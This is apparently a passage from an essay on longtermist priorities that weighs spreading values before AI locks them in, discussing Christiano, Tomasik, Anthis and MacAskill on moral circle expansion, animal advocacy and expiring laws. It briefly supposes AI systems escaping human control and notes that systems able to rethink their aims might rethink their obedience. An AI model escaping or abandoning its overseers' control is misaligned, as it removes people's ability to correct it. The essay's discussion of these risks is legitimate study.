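Reflection and competition together remove 70% of the gain, and the shorter lock-in removes 99% of what is left. How long a lock-in would last can therefore matter far more than whether the chance of convergence is 50% or 60%. But someone who thinks the two lengths are equally likely should expect a gain of 1,515 years, the average of 3,000 and 30, with nearly all of it coming from the longer lock-in.

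A second value that is ten times as significant would tie with the first if the same amount of work added only 0.001 to its chance of lasting. It would gain 300 years where the first gains 3,000, for the same total good. The standing of digital minds might resemble the second value if more is at stake each year but companies resist any change. Since either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, a tie like this is a reason to look for better evidence rather than to divide effort equally.

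A doubt changes the order of the values only if it affects some more than others. If someone becomes 90% confident, instead of 50%, that reflection would produce the first value anyway, the gain from that value falls from 3,000 years to 600. Freedom to dissent, with the same initial effect and the same discount for competition, would keep 6,000 years if reflection could not replace it. Two people who agree on all the facts about lock-in could therefore still disagree tenfold about the relative benefit of working on these two values.

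### The older debate about spreading values

The debate over whether to spread values before advanced AI arrives long predates current systems. In *Against moral advocacy*, the AI alignment researcher Christiano (2013) considered attempts to make people care more about animals, God or their ancestors in the hope of changing how a distant society uses its resources. Christiano thought such attempts were far-fetched and did not think the result would be particularly desirable even if they worked.

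One objection is that people are more willing to help with a cause most of them believe is good. Christiano gives this as one reason for preferring such causes, in a passage quoted in *Considerations for growing the pie*. Campaigns for opposing values can also cancel out. Suppose two groups each have 100 units of resources and spend 20 on persuading the public. If their efforts balance, public opinion stays the same and each group has only 80 left for its other goals. Both would be better off if neither campaigned, but each may be tempted to campaign whatever the other does.

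This argument changed the mind of at least one opponent, Brian Tomasik. He had defended spreading values in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, but later added a note that compromise was more valuable than he had recognised. He made an exception for arguments and thought experiments that help people discover what they really care about. Other groups should welcome these, whereas pure self-promotion wastes resources.

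Anthis (2018), in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, defends efforts to widen people's concern to include every being that can have experiences. Anthis doubts that the far future will be good on average. Powerful beings might use vast numbers of weaker ones for labour, experiments, entertainment or threats. Powerful beings might also easily overlook suffering in a mind with no face, such as a sophisticated program that mines asteroids.

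Anthis thinks the objection about cooperation has little force here, because hardly anyone is attached to narrow moral concern. People may hold tightly to their religion or their family's welfare, but nobody tells Anthis that they like to care about as few beings as possible. This is a good reply when people can widen their concern without giving anything up. A company that owned a billion digital minds would have a strong reason to resist, even if its directors had no objection in principle to wide moral concern.

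Anthis expects work on widening moral concern to stay more neglected than AI alignment, because people have a selfish reason to stop AI from harming them but no selfish reason to protect chickens. In 2018, Anthis knew of only one organisation in the effective altruism movement that was explicitly committed to widening moral concern for the sake of the far future, the Sentience Institute, which Anthis had co-founded. But Anthis also guesses that technical research is usually easier than changing society, and calls this the best argument for working on alignment instead.

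Anthis argues that it may be too late to improve values if we wait until AI is safe, as some people prefer. By then, developers might have locked in an AI system's values, or settlers might be leaving Earth too fast for new moral ideas to reach them. The strength of this argument depends on how likely it is that values will be locked in early.

Wider concern would also be decisive in only some futures. If AI systems escape human control, their makers' feelings about animals may have no effect. If people stay in control and reflect for long enough, they may come to care about animals without advocacy. Advocacy makes the most difference if people control AI but their values become fixed before they have thought much about other minds.

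Advocacy could still help even if it doesn't permanently change public opinion. Baumann points out in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* that it may inspire more people to work on the same problems. For example, a campaign that changed few laws might train the official who later writes the first rules on digital minds.

Longtermists have moved some way towards Anthis's priorities since 2018. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) writes that they now seem more concerned with risks from AI other than extinction. Hutchinson suggests this is because alignment looks more promising than it did, AI has advanced quickly, and people worry about how the United States is governed. Sociological explanations are also plausible, so the shift is weak evidence that the arguments have become stronger.

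### Whether today's work for animals would carry over

Many animal charities persuade companies to treat farmed animals better, and others support new foods that could replace farmed meat. AI could make some of what they achieve short-lived. Anthis does not expect factory farming to continue into the far future, because raising animals produces food inefficiently. If AI makes a cheap replacement possible in 20 years, a reform won today will spare animals about 20 years of worse treatment. That could be an enormous good, but it would not last beyond the transition.

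To have an effect after that, concern for animals must reach a lasting carrier and cover the beings that exist by then. Two campaigns could help hens equally, one by convincing people that cages are cruel and the other by convincing them that any creature able to suffer matters. Only the second is likely to help digital minds, but its message may be harder to turn into law because inspectors can't check a company's attitude to suffering in general.

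Cheap replacements for meat could strengthen or weaken the concern itself. People who no longer eat animals may become more sympathetic to them because they have less reason to deny that animals matter. But campaign groups could also disband after winning, leaving fewer experienced people to speak for stranger kinds of mind. The history of abolition offers some hope, since Brown thinks the women's rights campaign grew out of the campaign against slavery, although women could lead their own campaign.

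The medium ratings for animals don't show the large differences between species. Anthis thinks powerful beings will quite likely care a lot about animals such as elephants and chimpanzees, so extra work to help these animals may add little in the long run. Concern for fish and insects is less secure and depends more on whether people work to promote it.

Timing also affects how long the effects of a failure last. Anthis warns that confrontational protests can turn people against animal rights. Such a backlash might ordinarily fade within a decade, but if it came just as developers were deciding what their AI systems should value, its effects could last as long as those of a success.

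### Keeping values open to revision

One response to this uncertainty is to put off permanent decisions. *How to make the future better* proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set time, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. If AI makes history move faster, laws could instead expire after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

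MacAskill's practical example is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years, which took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Countries that distrust each other might similarly accept a trial arrangement for AI when they would refuse a permanent one.

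Expiry dates work better for some decisions than for others. A temporary ban on settling other star systems leaves every option open when it ends, but nobody can call back a fast spacecraft that left under a temporary permission.

AI systems could also be open to revising their values. MacAskill argues that a good method of moral reasoning is easier to get right than a correct set of values. An AI system with a slightly mistaken method may still find the method's errors, but it would tend to preserve a mistaken value. However, he expects companies to prefer AI systems with predictable and uncontroversial moral judgements. Developers who worry about losing control have a further reason to avoid building AI systems that can rethink their aims, since such systems might also rethink their obedience.

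Anthis's more basic objection is that keeping options open also allows bad outcomes. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours had argued that even someone unsure whether the future will be good should want civilisation to survive, since later generations will have more time to decide what to do. Anthis replies that this assumes they will decide well, which is uncertain.

The disagreement depends on how sure people are of today's rule and how reliably later reviews would improve it. Suppose people review a rule at regular intervals. Each review has a 1% chance of replacing a good rule with a bad one, and a 20% chance of replacing a bad rule with a good one. Over a long period the rule will be good about 95% of the time, however it started, so making today's rule permanent is better only if one is more than about 95% sure that it is good. If the two chances are equal, the rule will be good only half the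 time, and making it permanent is better for anyone more than 50% sure of it.

Reviews may be less reliable when someone profits from a bad rule. If owners of digital minds dominated each review, they could remove protections one at a time and renew their own privileges without debate. MacAskill describes a similar obstacle in voting reform, where a new method would change who holds power. Researchers have recommended better methods for decades, but he knows of no major institution that has applied their findings to a significant degree.

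The model also suggests treating different rules differently. Leo said that people already know many of the ethical principles AI should follow and mainly lack institutions to apply them. MacAskill thinks that nobody yet has the wisdom to decide what rights AI systems should have or how to divide up space. Each could be right about some rules. Many people could reasonably be more than 95% sure that it is wrong to torture a digital mind for fun, and could want to ban it permanently, but hardly anyone could be as sure how many votes a digital mind should have.
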